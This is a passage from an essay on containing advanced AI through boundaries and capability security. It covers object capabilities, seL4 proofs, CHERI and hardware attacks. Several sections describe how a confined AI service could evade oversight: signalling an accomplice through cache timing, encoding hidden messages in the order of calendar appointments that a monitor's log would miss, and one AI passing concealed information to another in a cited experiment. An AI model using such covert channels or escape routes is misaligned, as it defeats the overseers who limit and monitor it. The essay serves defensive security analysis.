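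Dalrymple uses surgery, a massive physical intrusion, to explain what his own version lacks. An overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgeon from cutting even though the patient had asked for the operation. He would like to have what he calls "boundary protocols", Critch's broader idea of procedures for crossing boundaries safely, but in 2024 he did not see how to work out the mathematics. Critch's account of Alex and Bailey points to the right answer, since the patient's own decision led to the incision. But it doesn't settle what her consent covers if the surgeon finds a second tumour while she is unconscious, or help with an accident victim who arrives unconscious and never agreed to anything.

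Children are a harder case for respecting boundaries. A father who stops his daughter from running into the road overrides her decision, and an AI that respected her decision rule would let her run. A commenter on *Part 3a* asks whether a child's boundaries become complete at ten, fifteen, twenty or some other age, and asks a similar question about people who gradually lose their agency as they die. A newborn already has skin and senses, so she probably has a boundary under the definition, but the definition doesn't determine the age at which her refusal should outweigh her father's judgement. People settle that by law and custom, and they disagree about it.

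Finally, suppose a man asks a doctor to help him die. His decision rule is working, so the doctor seems to cross his boundary without violating it. But the definition also describes a living system as one whose decisions keep it going, and this decision would end his life. An AI therefore can't protect both his decision and his survival. The conflict is milder when someone agrees to a dangerous fight for money. The definition doesn't rank autonomy and survival, so whoever writes the specification has to decide which takes priority.

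### Whether the mathematics can find an agent

The separation that Critch describes is a version of a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that screens off an inside from an outside. Once an observer knows the blanket, learning about one side gives no further information about the other. Abram Demski, in *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* (2023), presents an objection that he credits to Sam Eisenstat. In a model of the world with a separate variable for every place at every moment, a blanket is a fixed selection of these variables. A dog chasing a stick on a beach moves from place to place, so no fixed selection will always contain all of the dog and nothing else. A modeller could add a variable for "the dog, wherever it is", but she would have to identify the dog first, so she wouldn't need a blanket to find it.

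John Wentworth, another researcher, replied that the variables don't have to be places. "The temperature of the dog's skin" can be a variable even though the skin moves. He still thinks the boundaries of agents are basically Markov blankets, but he accepts that the simplest version leaves out something about the agent's location. Demski later added a note that his argument had assumed more than it needed to about how blankets relate to cause and effect. He remained worried that variables of Wentworth's kind might have no clear causal order, which Critch needs to tell perceptions from actions.

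Another commenter noticed that Critch's formalism computes the boundary from the state of the whole world, so the boundary can move with the dog along the beach. That seems to answer the original objection, but it doesn't explain how anyone would discover the right computation without already knowing what a dog is. This is a serious problem for the hope that an alien mind would find human boundaries unaided. It is less serious for Dalrymple, because he mainly expects people to help build the model, and they can label the humans in it.

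A boundary also doesn't show that something is an agent, let alone one that matters. Contributors to the discussion of *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* argued about a rock, which has a clear edge and may last longer than any animal. One reply was that living things act to preserve their boundaries and rocks don't, and Critch includes this in his definition. But bacteria also preserve their boundaries, and we wouldn't want an AI to defend them against antibiotics. Dalrymple's answer is sensible but relies on a moral judgment. He says he mainly means the boundaries of humans, and to some degree those of plants, animals and perhaps institutions.

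### Who draws the line

Critics can therefore say that the approach still depends on values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on boundaries, it is deeply controversial whether they belong to the world or to the way minds organise it. Even the split between perception and action is open to doubt. Scott Garrabrant, whose work on agents influenced Critch's, called *Part 3a* his favourite thing on LessWrong in the past year, but he thought that some parts of a boundary would seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. Critch suggested calculating each side's share of control and assigning every feature to the side with more. Garrabrant agreed that this would produce an answer but doubted that the resulting categories would be natural.

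Some critics want boundaries to serve a purpose from the start. One reader of *Part 3a* compares them to cars, which are useful for getting somewhere as long as people remember to get out. He would ask which boundaries work well for a given situation and goal. A reader of *Part 1* wants to know when to ignore a wrongly drawn boundary. Answering either question requires some idea of what boundaries are for, and people with different values will disagree about that.

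Supporters can fairly reply that people who disagree about God can still agree about who owns which house, because they rely on a deed and a land registry, neither of which requires a theory of the good life. A reader of the dialogue similarly suggests that builders of AI systems could adopt the boundaries that local law already protects. Values shaped those laws, but an AI would only need to learn the resulting boundaries. But existing law has few rules about the unclaimed parts of space or copies of a mind, which a superintelligence might care about most.

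Carlsmith gives the best reason to think this kind of limited agreement is worth having. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who love paperclips and spend their own money filling their garages with them. A liberal society has no obvious reason to object to this sect, any more than to stamp collectors. He uses the sect to separate two fears about AI that people often treat as one. The first is that AIs will kill and steal, and the second is that they will gain enough power to fill the future with things humans consider worthless. Killing and stealing violate boundaries, but the second outcome might not if the AIs acquired their resources fairly.

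So success under premise 1 would achieve less than value alignment would. If it works, people keep their lives and homes, but most of the universe may still become paperclips. Someone who thinks that would be a tragedy will not accept boundaries as a substitute for shared values. Peterson and her co-authors could answer that humans have never agreed on what to do with the universe either.

Carlsmith wants more than non-interference. He thinks decent agents give some weight to what others want, simply because they want it. This means not killing or enslaving those with different values, and helping them when that takes little sacrifice. He thinks humans, too, should try to be the sort of creatures that aliens would not fear if they were about to create us. He also doesn't treat boundaries as absolute. Nobody may torture a child in a private living room, but an AI that had learned only to stay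 out would not intervene. He expects the same rule against torture to apply one day to digital minds on a home computer.

He doesn't claim that this ethic is settled, or that most agents would arrive at it by themselves. Yudkowsky thinks such niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to creatures that evolved, and doesn't expect AIs to have it by default. If Yudkowsky is right, engineers would have to build an internalised boundary into the machine deliberately, like any other value. It would be smaller than "human values" and easier to write down, but still difficult to build in.

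Enforcement avoids that difficulty, since a lock can stop a burglar who has no concept of property. People must still agree on where to put the locks. This is easiest inside a computer, where a system's designers can decide exactly what each program can access before running anything.

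## How object capabilities make a boundary in software

On most computers, what a program can access depends on the account it runs under. Every file has an *access list* of the accounts that may read or change it. When a user starts a program, the operating system gives the program all of that user's access.

Suppose Ruth runs a program that sorts a list of names. It only needs to read one file and write another, but it could also delete every other file she has, because it runs as Ruth and she is allowed to delete her own files. Access that a program has because of whose account it runs under, whatever its task, is called *ambient authority*. Access lists work fairly well for keeping Ruth's colleagues out of her files, but they protect her poorly from the programs she runs, because they are designed as if a program does only what its user intends. Ruth can't count on that, since she didn't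 write the sorting program.

*The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) uses the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks and save the score in one file. With only that much access, a corrupted copy could stop working or show a false score. On the desktop systems of the time, it could also search the user's email for anything worth selling and use the computer to send spam.

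Under the *principle of least authority*, a component gets only the access its current task needs. This is hard to achieve with a list of permissions drawn up in advance, because nobody knows which file the user will open next. Asking the user to approve each new permission creates so many dialog boxes that the program soon becomes unpleasant to use.

Miller and colleagues illustrate a better way by comparing two old Unix commands for copying a file. With `cp`, the user types the names of two files and the program looks them up itself, so it must be able to open any file she might name. With `cat`, the command shell opens the two files first and passes the program a direct connection to each, so pointing to a file also grants access to it. `cat` needs no other access, although Unix gives it all of the user's access anyway.

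Polaris, a prototype from HP Labs, applied this idea to ordinary Windows software. It ran Excel in a separate account with almost no access. When the user double-clicked a spreadsheet, as she would have done anyway, Excel gained access to that spreadsheet. According to Miller and colleagues, people using Polaris regularly left macros switched on, which was a well-known way to catch a virus.

### How a program gets a reference

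Ruth now hires a superintelligent service to rearrange her calendar for next week. In an object-capability system, she hands it one reference rather than giving it her password or running it under her account. The service can affect only what it can reach through that reference.

In the object-capability model set out in *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a running system consists of objects, each combining code with references to other objects. An object can affect another only by sending it a message, and it needs a reference to do so. The message can carry further references. There must be no other route between objects, which rules out some popular programming languages. C++ lets a program turn any whole number into a pointer to memory, and so forge a reference. Ordinary Java lets objects communicate through shared variables without holding references to each other.

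Some references are in place when the system starts. After that, an object can get one in only three ways:

- **Creation.** An object that makes a new object holds the first reference to it.
- **Endowment.** The maker can build references that it already holds into the new object.
- **Introduction.** An object that holds references to two others can send one of them a reference to the other.

So every new connection comes from an existing one. If no chain of references links the calendar service to Ruth's bank account, no series of messages can create one. If a few objects have references on both sides, whether the service can reach the account depends on what those objects do. Ruth's security adviser can concentrate on those few objects, which is much easier than understanding the service.

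The service can't get around this limit by writing new software. However many helper programs it writes, and even if they are all better than anything a human has written, it can't give them references it doesn't have. Miller requires the part of the system that loads new code to follow the same rule, so a newly loaded program must start with only the access that whoever loaded it chose to supply.

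### Lending access and taking it back

A reference works for whoever holds it. The service can therefore *delegate*, for example by passing its reference to another program that specialises in train timetables. Ruth would gain little by forbidding this, because the service could keep the reference and relay the other program's requests.

Ruth can limit what the reference lets the service do, which is known as *attenuation*. Her calendar program makes a small object that accepts only two kinds of message. One lists the times and lengths of next week's appointments, and the other moves an appointment that Ruth has marked as movable. The object has no way to delete an appointment, invite a guest or show her private notes, however the service phrases its request.

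She can also make the access temporary. The standard method, the *caretaker*, dates from work by Redell in 1974 and needs only a few lines of code. Ruth's program creates a switch, which starts on, and a control for it. It also creates a forwarder that passes messages to the limited calendar while the switch is on and returns an error when it is off. Ruth gives the forwarder to the service and keeps the control. When she turns the switch off on Friday, the service still has its reference to the forwarder, but the forwarder rejects every message. The timetable program loses access at the same time because it was using the same forwarder.

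This fails if the calendar hands out direct references to its contents, such as individual appointments, because the service could keep using those references after Friday. Miller describes a stronger version, called a *membrane*, which puts a forwarder around every reference that passes in either direction and controls all the forwarders with one switch. Even a membrane can't take back information the service has already read, such as the fact that Ruth is seeing an oncologist on Tuesday.

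Some researchers thought they had proved that capability systems could not revoke access. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro trace the mistake to analyzing only how a system arranges its permissions. *Robust Composition* defines *permission* as a direct right to use something and *authority* as everything an object can cause, including through other objects. Ruth's service has no permission to use her full calendar, but it has authority to change parts of it, because the forwarder and the limited calendar act on its requests. Ruth revokes that authority without changing any permissions.

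The distinction between permission and authority also matters to anyone checking a system. A list of everything with permission to use the calendar would not include the service. A security officer needs to know about authority, which is much harder to work out because it depends on what every program will do in future. The officer usually can't determine it exactly, but can easily make a safe overestimate by following all the references and assuming that every object on the way does the worst it can. Under that assumption, the service might get the full calendar, since the objects between them could hand it over. If the officer has read those objects' code and knows that they never do this, the officer can lower the estimate.

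Ruth therefore has to trust some short pieces of code, which a person can check, but she doesn't have to trust the service. If she makes a mistake in the forwarder, she mostly endangers herself. If the same feature were built into the operating system, a mistake in it would endanger everyone who uses that system.

Online calendars already offer something a bit like object capabilities. Someone who connects an AI assistant to a calendar will often approve an access token, which works for whoever holds it and which she can cancel later. But these tokens tend to grant broad permissions, such as editing all of her events, so the assistant may have far more access than the job requires.

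### Counting what an attacker could reach

Security researchers often represent access as a grid called an *access matrix*. Each row is a component, such as a program, and each column is a resource, such as a file. A filled cell means the component has access to the resource. Miller and colleagues fill in a cell for any authority, direct or indirect, so that the grid shows what an attacker could damage by taking over each component.

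Suppose a system has ten components and 200 resources. If every component can use every resource, there are 10 × 200 = 2,000 permissions. Limiting each component to the five resources it needs leaves 10 × 5 = 50, which seems to remove 97.5% of the exposure.

That percentage gives every cell equal weight. Suppose an attacker could do £100 of damage with each of 199 resources and £100,000 with the last one, a bank account. A component with access to everything then represents £119,900 of possible damage, and ten of them represent £1,199,000. If access is cut to 50 filled cells and only one component can use the bank account, the total falls to £104,900, about 9% of the original. If all ten components need the bank account, the same 50 cells represent £1,004,000, about 84% of the original.

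Miller and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest imagining taller rows for components more likely to fail and wider columns for resources that could do more damage. They don't draw the grid that way because hardly anyone knows the right sizes.

They also apply the grid at four levels: the people in an organisation, the programs each person runs, the modules in each program and the objects in each module. For example, an email program might need both the address book and a connection to the internet. Its encryption module needs neither, so a flaw in that module should not let an attacker write to all of the user's friends. Reductions in access multiply from one level to the next. If Ruth's programs have half of her access on average, and each program's modules have half of that program's access, the modules have a quarter of hers.

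*Gaming the Future* illustrates this with a fractal. Dividing a red square into nine smaller squares and removing the middle one leaves 8/9 of the red. Repeating this on every remaining square leaves (8/9)ⁿ of the red after n levels, which is about 62% after four levels and 31% after ten. The share approaches zero as the number of levels grows.

The book states that its pictures are not even remotely to scale and that it has no way to quantify what they show. The figure of 8/9 comes from the geometry of the fractal, not from any measurement of software. Real systems also contain old programs that nobody can divide further. The system can put such a program in a box that limits its access to everything else, but every part of the program still has access to everything the program has. If a fifth of the exposure were in boxes of this kind, about 45% of the total exposure would remain after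 ten levels, and adding more levels could never reduce it below 20%.

The evidence that this works in practice comes mainly from prototypes. One was CapDesk, an experimental desktop written in E, a programming language that follows the object-capability rules. Its web browser could, in principle, safely use a display module written by an attacker. Outside reviewers examined the browser's security, but Miller and colleagues say it was not yet a practical browser. They expected people to replace old software piece by piece, gaining some safety each time.

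### What intelligence can and cannot do

Supporters say that this kind of security does not depend on the attacker's intelligence, and in a narrow sense they are right. As long as the system enforces the rules, the service can get a reference only by creation, endowment or introduction, and no message it sends, however clever, can change that.

But the system has to enforce the rules, and this depends on the *trusted computing base*, all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Intelligence helps greatly in finding bugs there, so supporters are interested in seL4, an operating system kernel with a mathematical proof of security, and CHERI, which adds capabilities to processors. Miller also excludes *side channels*, which leak information through physical effects such as timing, because he is describing the model rather than the machines that run it.

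The claim is also weaker between computers. Inside one machine, the system can keep references separate from ordinary data. To send a reference over a network, it has to rely on cryptography and therefore on secret numbers. Miller accepts that a program may have any number it can work out, including somebody's private key. So the boundary depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard even for a superintelligence, which seems likely but is unproven. Some object-capability rules can't be enforced between machines without mutual trust.

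Intelligence also helps the service misuse the access it has. Ruth allowed it to move appointments, so it could put an important negotiation straight after her night flight, or arrange for her never to meet a colleague who is suspicious of it. The object-capability rules allow both, because both only move appointments that she marked as movable.

The service might find mistakes in the objects it is allowed to use. If the limited calendar misreads an unusual date, the service might be able to move appointments in other weeks. It would then have more authority than Ruth intended, even though it hadn't forged anything. It might also persuade her to hand over another reference.

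Another problem is that a service with many customers can accumulate a great deal of authority even if each customer follows the principle of least authority. Ruth's reference reveals very little, but a million other customers may have given the same service similar references. The service might then be able to see that two companies' lawyers are suddenly busy at the same times and infer that the companies are about to merge.

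### Why access control is only one tool of six

The six tools that the homeowner used on her plumber are meant to align an agent's decisions with its principal's interests, which Tulloh and Miller call *decision alignment*. Capability security supplies only the third tool, limiting the actions available to the agent, though it can help a little with two others.

| Tool | What Ruth might do | What capability security adds |
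|---|---|---|
| Select | Choose this service over a rival | Nothing |
| Inspect | Have an expert study how the service works | Nothing |
| Allow | Let it move certain appointments next week | The limit itself |
| Explain | Say that she wants Wednesday evening free | The reference shows which calendar she means |
| Reward | Pay more if the week goes well | Nothing |
| Monitor | Look through the changes | The forwarder can keep a log |

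Foresight Institute notes that a security analysis alone doesn't cover whether an agent would benefit from misbehaving. Some actions would harm Ruth and benefit the service, while others would harm them both. If she can block the first kind, she has made progress, because the service has no motive for the second, though it might still harm them both by mistake. But she has to know what the service would count as a benefit. She can guess that a human assistant would want money or an easier job. A superintelligence might benefit from a moved meeting in a way that would never occur to her.

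The hope that all six tools will still work on advanced AI seems too optimistic about inspection and monitoring. Foresight Institute's own chapter describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had inside information about Microsoft it was not supposed to reveal. When asked for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. People found this cryptic, but a second AI worked out the bad news and changed its recommendation.

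Ruth's service could do something similar with its one limited reference. Ten meetings of equal length fit into ten slots in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders. The service and an accomplice who can see her calendar could agree beforehand on a different message for each order. Ruth would not notice the message, even though her log would record every move.

She could respond by letting the service move only two meetings, which leaves it two possible orders but makes it much less useful. A calendar is also an easy case, because the job is small and she can describe it precisely. If she asked a superintelligence to run a hospital, the least authority it needed would include the drug supply, the staff rota and the patients' records. She could still keep it away from the hospital's pension fund. But most of the harm it could do would be within the access the job requires, and she would have to rely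 on the other five tools to protect against that.

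## Verified kernels and capability hardware

The limits that Ruth put on her calendar service hold only if the machine running it enforces them. The *kernel*, the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor, does much of this enforcement. It decides which program runs next and which parts of memory each program can use. An attacker who took over the kernel could read Ruth's private notes without holding any references, so the kernel is in the trusted computing base of every program on the machine.

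Most kernels are far too big for anyone to check. Heiser's *seL4* (2026) puts mainstream operating systems at tens of millions of lines of code and uses a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. By that rule, a system with 20 million lines has 20,000 to 60,000 bugs. A *microkernel* does only the few jobs that need full control and leaves the file system, network software and device drivers to run as ordinary programs. Heiser's group in Sydney created the seL4 microkernel, which has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines. The same rule would still give it 10 to 36 bugs, and one might be enough for an attacker, so the group set out to prove that seL4 had none.

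seL4 also controls access by capabilities, including access to each piece of memory and each communication channel. *Gaming the Future* describes this kind of access control as the best foundation its authors know for voluntary cooperation between intelligent systems, and seL4 is its main example of software that might enforce it perfectly.

### The chain of proofs

seL4's developers wrote an *abstract specification*, a mathematical description of how the kernel should respond to anything a program asks of it. They then proved that the C code, the version that programmers write and read, behaves as specified and does nothing else. This property is *functional correctness*. It rules out whole families of common mistakes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Testing can try only some of the possible requests, while the proof covers all of them.

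They finished this proof on 29 July 2009. According to Heiser, it took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools, and needed 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. No human could reliably check that much, so a program called Isabelle checks every step. With later extensions, the proofs now total well over a million lines.

A compiler translates the kernel's C code into the binary instructions a processor runs, and a buggy compiler could turn correct C into an insecure kernel. The developers use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of its own code. They use a separate set of tools to prove that the binary GCC produced does what the C code is supposed to do, instead of trying to prove GCC itself correct.

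A kernel could also follow a bad specification perfectly, so the developers proved properties of the specification itself. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists three that the kernel enforces if designers set the system up correctly. *Integrity* means a program can't change data without authorisation. *Confidentiality* means it can't learn other programs' information without authorisation, and *availability* means it can't interfere with their use of resources. So the calendar service could not alter or read Ruth's bank records, or use up the memory her banking program needs. The kernel takes any memory it needs for a program's request from that program's own allowance, so a program that makes endless requests uses up only its own memory.

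The seL4 Foundation, which coordinates work on the kernel, reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009. It also points to CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof. Researchers who had found errors in every other compiler they tested ran tests on CompCert for about six years of processor time and never got it to produce wrong code. Supporters seem to be right that the part a proof covers contains no errors for a cleverer attacker to find.

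### What the developers assume

All of this is conditional. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the conditions, of which these matter most:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm processors are correct. They handle entry to and exit from the kernel, and they operate some hardware directly.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel in the right state.
- The hardware works as its formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it. The kernel also manages the caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data, correctly.
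- No device misuses *direct memory access* (DMA), which lets a network card, for example, write to memory without going through the processor. A malicious card could otherwise overwrite the kernel.
- Information leaks only through channels that the model includes. The model leaves out timing, so the developers know that this assumption is false. Only the confidentiality proof needs it.

The developers argue that a short list of assumptions is much easier to check than a whole kernel. That is true, but an attacker can read the list too. A superintelligence would have little reason to study the 8,500 proven lines when about 1,500 others have no proof.

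Events in 2026 give some idea of what it might find. In July, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) disclosed a critical flaw in the kernel's cache maintenance. A program with enough authority could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. The flaw had been in every earlier version and affected some verified configurations. The developers had assumed that cache maintenance was correct rather than proving it, so the flaw doesn't reveal an error in the verified code. Systems built with either of seL4's two main toolkits don't give their components the access needed to trigger the flaw, which shows the benefit of least authority.

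The next release fixed more problems outside the proofs, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of them. This gives Premise 2 mixed support. The proofs worked as intended, since all the security flaws in the July release were in parts of the kernel they didn't cover. But people run those parts too, and they had contained serious mistakes for years.

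### Processors, cores and timing

The proofs apply only to particular combinations of processor and settings. In 2024, the seL4 Foundation counted 18 of 32 configurations as verified. The table shows the best-covered configuration for each type of processor, based on the Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and the proofs it announced later in 2026.

| Processor | C code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality |
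|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved in 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved | Not proved | Not proved |

The proof down to binary code covers the 32-bit Arm configuration. RISC-V International's *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* also refers to such a proof for RISC-V, a family of processors with an open design. The x86 processors in most servers and many laptops have the weakest proof coverage. In 2026, developers proved functional correctness on RISC-V for a version of seL4 that lets critical and less critical tasks, such as controlling a car's brakes and playing its radio, share a processor. They found some of the problems fixed in July while working on that version.

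All these proofs are for a single processor core, but even a cheap phone has several. If two cores run kernel code at once, one can change data that the other is still using. Lewis (2024) explains that existing methods for proving such code correct work on small, self-contained algorithms. seL4 is harder because its parts depend heavily on one another and any new proof has to fit with a million lines of existing proof. *Practical Rely/Guarantee Verification of an Efficient Lock for seL4 on Multicore Architectures* (Colvin, Hayes and colleagues) verifies one component, a lock that makes cores take turns. The main plan is to verify a *multikernel*, which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. In March 2026, Heiser described this as still in progress.

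Timing is a more worrying gap for anyone trying to contain a superintelligence. Suppose the calendar service has a helper program that can read Ruth's appointments but can't reach the internet. An accomplice program on the same machine can reach the internet but not the appointments, and neither program has a capability to message the other. They still share the processor's cache. To send a 1, the helper reads a lot of memory, which pushes the accomplice's data out of the cache, and the accomplice notices that its next reads are slow. To send a 0, the helper does nothing. Even at 100 bits a second, an appointment of 50 letters, at 8 bits each, would take four seconds to send.

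*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison 2026) describes an effort, partly funded by the Foresight Institute, to prevent such leaks. The kernel would give each program its own section of the larger caches. Smaller caches are harder to divide, so the kernel would wipe them each time it switched programs. It would then wait until a fixed moment before starting the next program, so that no program could learn anything from how long the wipe took.

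This needs hardware support. Earlier tests found that x86 and Arm processors could not wipe some of the places where one program can leave traces that another can detect. Researchers in Sydney and Zurich have added the missing features to an experimental RISC-V processor. The proof that seL4 uses these features correctly is unfinished, and it would not help people whose processors lack them.

### From a correct kernel to a secure system

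Code can match its specification even when the specification leaves out something users need. Heiser notes that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect, because their expectations are informal. In an example from Sison, a program on seL4 asks to receive a signal and waits until another program sends one. In the meantime, the kernel may handle any number of unrelated requests. A programmer who reads the manual would expect the waiting program to find everything else as it left it, but the existing proofs don't establish this. Sison's team has nearly finished proving it for some cases.

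The security properties can also be narrower than their names suggest. The confidentiality proof presented by NICTA (2013), the Australian research body where the team then worked, applied only with direct memory access (DMA) disabled and without device interrupts, the signals a keyboard or network card sends to the processor when it needs a response. The proof also covers only information passing between programs that the designer has put in separate security domains, so two programs in the same domain don't get the same guarantee.

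Even an ideal kernel doesn't make the rest of the system secure. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that someone who downloads seL4 may not have a verified configuration, and that a verified kernel doesn't isolate anything if the designer sets the system up badly. If whoever installs the calendar service mistakenly gives it a capability for Ruth's bank account, seL4 will let the service use it. On some configurations, designers can specify which capabilities each component should have, and a verified program then sets up the system to match. This prevents mistakes in setting up the system as specified, but the specification could still be bad.

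Proving the rest of the system correct would take a lot of work. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If a hospital's software needed a specification 100 times as long as seL4's, the proof would take 100² times seL4's 11 person-years, or 110,000 person-years. Splitting the software into 100 equal modules could in theory cut this to 1,100 person-years, but Heiser calls such a reduction highly optimistic because the modules also need specifications for how they fit together. AI systems that write proofs may change these estimates. Without them, it is more practical to verify a few critical components and use the kernel to contain everything else.

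In the best-known test of this approach, DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded work to put seL4 into an unmanned helicopter and other vehicles. The engineers first moved all of a vehicle's existing software into a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer running on top of seL4. This step alone did not improve security. They then moved the trusted components out and ran each one separately on seL4, leaving only the less trusted software in the virtual machine, under the ordinary operating system Linux.

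A *red team*, a group that attacks a system to test it, then tried to take over the aircraft. Press accounts of the 2015 exercise said the attackers started with access to one part of the aircraft's computer system, so the main question was whether they could reach the flight controls from there. According to the developers' account in *seL4* (Andronick, 2018), the team could take control of the camera and the Linux virtual machine but could not send malicious commands to the flight computer.

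*Gaming the Future* gives a more favourable account, in which the red team reported no progress towards finding exploitable flaws. That is consistent with Andronick's account if it refers only to seL4. It would be wrong about the helicopter, because control of a reconnaissance aircraft's camera is a serious breach. The book also says that no other software has withstood such an attack, which goes well beyond what Andronick reports. In 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to steal a drone that ran seL4. According to Heiser, nobody managed to compromise it.

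The book rightly argues that such tests matter even when there is a proof, because a proof and a red team have different weaknesses and attackers can target the proof's assumptions. But these attackers were humans with limited time, and a superintelligence could examine those assumptions far more thoroughly than any red team has. Surviving years of use and attack also doesn't mean that the assumptions are sound, since the cache flaw disclosed in July 2026 had been in every earlier version.

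### Capabilities in the processor

seL4 keeps programs apart, but it doesn't stop a mistake inside a program from exposing everything that the program can reach. In 2014, researchers disclosed a bug of this kind, Heartbleed, in software that protects web traffic. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was 64,000 characters long and ask for it back. The server returned the message along with whatever came next in its memory, which sometimes included passwords.

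CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, uses the processor to catch such mistakes. An ordinary pointer is a number that gives a location in memory. A CHERI pointer, which its designers call a capability, also contains *bounds*, which mark the stretch of memory it covers, and *permissions*, such as permission to read or write. The processor checks both whenever a program uses the pointer. If the server had used a pointer whose bounds ended where the attacker's message ended, its attempt to read further would have failed.

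This works only if programs can't write their own bounds, so each capability has a *tag*, an extra bit that the hardware keeps where programs can't write to it directly. If a program overwrites any part of a capability with ordinary data, the hardware clears the tag, and programs can no longer use that capability. Programs can make new capabilities only from ones they already have, and a new one can't have wider bounds or more permissions. For example, a program with a capability to read and write bytes 1,000 to 1,063 can make one that only allows reading bytes 1,016 to 1,031. It can't turn the new capability back into the original. So even a C++ program can't forge a reference on a CHERI processor.

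In 2022, researchers from Cambridge, Edinburgh and the chip designer Arm published a machine-checked proof that Arm's version of CHERI follows this rule. They worked from Arm's instruction specification, which is about 62,000 lines long. They showed that running code can't increase the authority it can reach, whatever instructions it uses, until it passes control to other code. This property is very close to the rule for object references in Miller's model.

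CHERI is less helpful when a program needs to take access back. A program may reuse a piece of memory while an old capability for it is still valid. seL4 can revoke capabilities because the kernel keeps track of them. CHERI capabilities can be anywhere in a program's memory, so software has to search for the old ones and clear their tags.

The overhead looks manageable. On a 64-bit machine, a capability takes up 128 bits, twice as much as an ordinary pointer, and the tags add one bit for every 128, or less than 1% of memory. In early measurements on Arm's prototype, Cambridge researchers found that standard test programs ran roughly 15% slower, and they estimated that a more mature design could reduce this to a few per cent. Most software also needs few changes. When the Cambridge group adapted about six million lines of desktop software, they had to change only about 1,600 lines, or 0.026%.

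*Gaming the Future* says that CHERI "is shipping in recent ARM chips", which is misleading. The chip in question is Morello, a research prototype that Arm developed with support from the British government. Arm began distributing Morello boards to researchers and companies in 2022, but it didn't add CHERI to the phone and server chips its customers were selling at the time.

CHERI has moved towards the market faster on RISC-V. Microsoft released an open design for small connected devices in 2023, and Codasip began offering a CHERI processor design for licence. In 2025, RISC-V International was still working on a common standard. A superintelligence would probably run on large data-centre machines, which are very different from these small devices.

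People can't yet combine CHERI with the full seL4 proofs either, because none of the kernel's verified configurations uses a CHERI processor. Both sets of proofs stop at a specification of the processor's instructions, so neither shows that the chip in a particular machine matches it. Heiser says that "all bets are off" if the hardware is faulty or an attacker can make it malfunction by physical means.

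## Attacks on hardware and by physical force

A proof about a computer's software no longer protects anyone if the chip misbehaves or someone carries the computer out of the building. This is the first serious objection to premise 2. Duettmann agrees that people need security at every level, including the hardware. Peterson and colleagues concentrate on operating systems because these are currently the easiest way for attackers to get in. That makes sense against today's criminals, but a superintelligence that couldn't break into the operating system would try something else.

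### Leaks from a working processor

The calendar service's helper could signal to an accomplice through their shared cache, but it had to do so deliberately. Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, can get secrets out of a program that isn't designed to leak them.

A modern processor guesses which instruction comes next, works ahead and discards the results if the guess was wrong. Engineers call this *speculative execution*, and it makes computers much faster. Suppose Ruth's banking program checks each request before looking anything up. The processor may guess that the request will pass and do the lookup early. When the check fails, the processor discards the answer, but the lookup has already changed what is in the cache. An attacker who has steered the processor into guessing wrongly can measure that change and work out part of the secret, even though the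 banking program has followed its specification throughout.

The assumption that discarded work leaves no trace is false. Anyone who can run a program on the same machine can try to exploit the traces, including a stranger who rents part of the same cloud server. Chip makers have added many fixes since 2018, but researchers keep getting round them. In May 2025, a group at ETH Zurich defeated one of Intel's hardware fixes and read protected memory at about 5,600 bytes a second. At that speed, reading 16 gigabytes takes about a month, but reading a 32-byte encryption key takes about six thousandths of a second if the attacker knows where it is.

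Such leaks matter more between computers than inside one. A program on seL4 can't use another program's capabilities just by learning which ones it holds. But a reference sent over a network depends on a secret number, and anyone who reads that number can use the reference.

A superintelligence would probably be very good at finding new leaks, since this takes a detailed understanding of a complicated chip and patience with noisy measurements. The main defense is *time protection*, which means dividing or wiping the caches and switching programs at fixed moments. If the kernel switched programs every 10 milliseconds and set aside 0.1 milliseconds for wiping, the processor would lose 1% of its time, and each program would also have a smaller cache. That slowdown seems acceptable, but programs on different cores could still leak information because they compete for the same route to memory,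 which ordinary processors can't divide between them. Ruth could avoid the problem by running her banking program on its own computer.

### Memory that changes by itself

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells packed into rows. In 2014, researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row can disturb the charge in the rows next to it, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. This effect, called *Rowhammer*, breaks the assumption that memory keeps what a program last wrote to it.

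A changed bit in memory is worse for the proposal than a leak. seL4 records in memory which programs may use which resources, so a changed bit in the wrong place could give a program access that nobody granted. CHERI has the same weakness in principle, because a changed bit could widen the bounds of a capability and leave its tag in place. The processor would then accept the wider bounds as genuine.

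As with Spectre, the attacker only has to run a program on the machine. Manufacturers built defences into newer memory, but in September 2025 researchers from ETH Zurich and Google caused memory errors in all 15 of the recent modules they tested, which came from one large manufacturer. They took full control of an ordinary computer in less than two minutes. That year, a team in Toronto also caused errors in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card. By changing one bit, they reduced an AI model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

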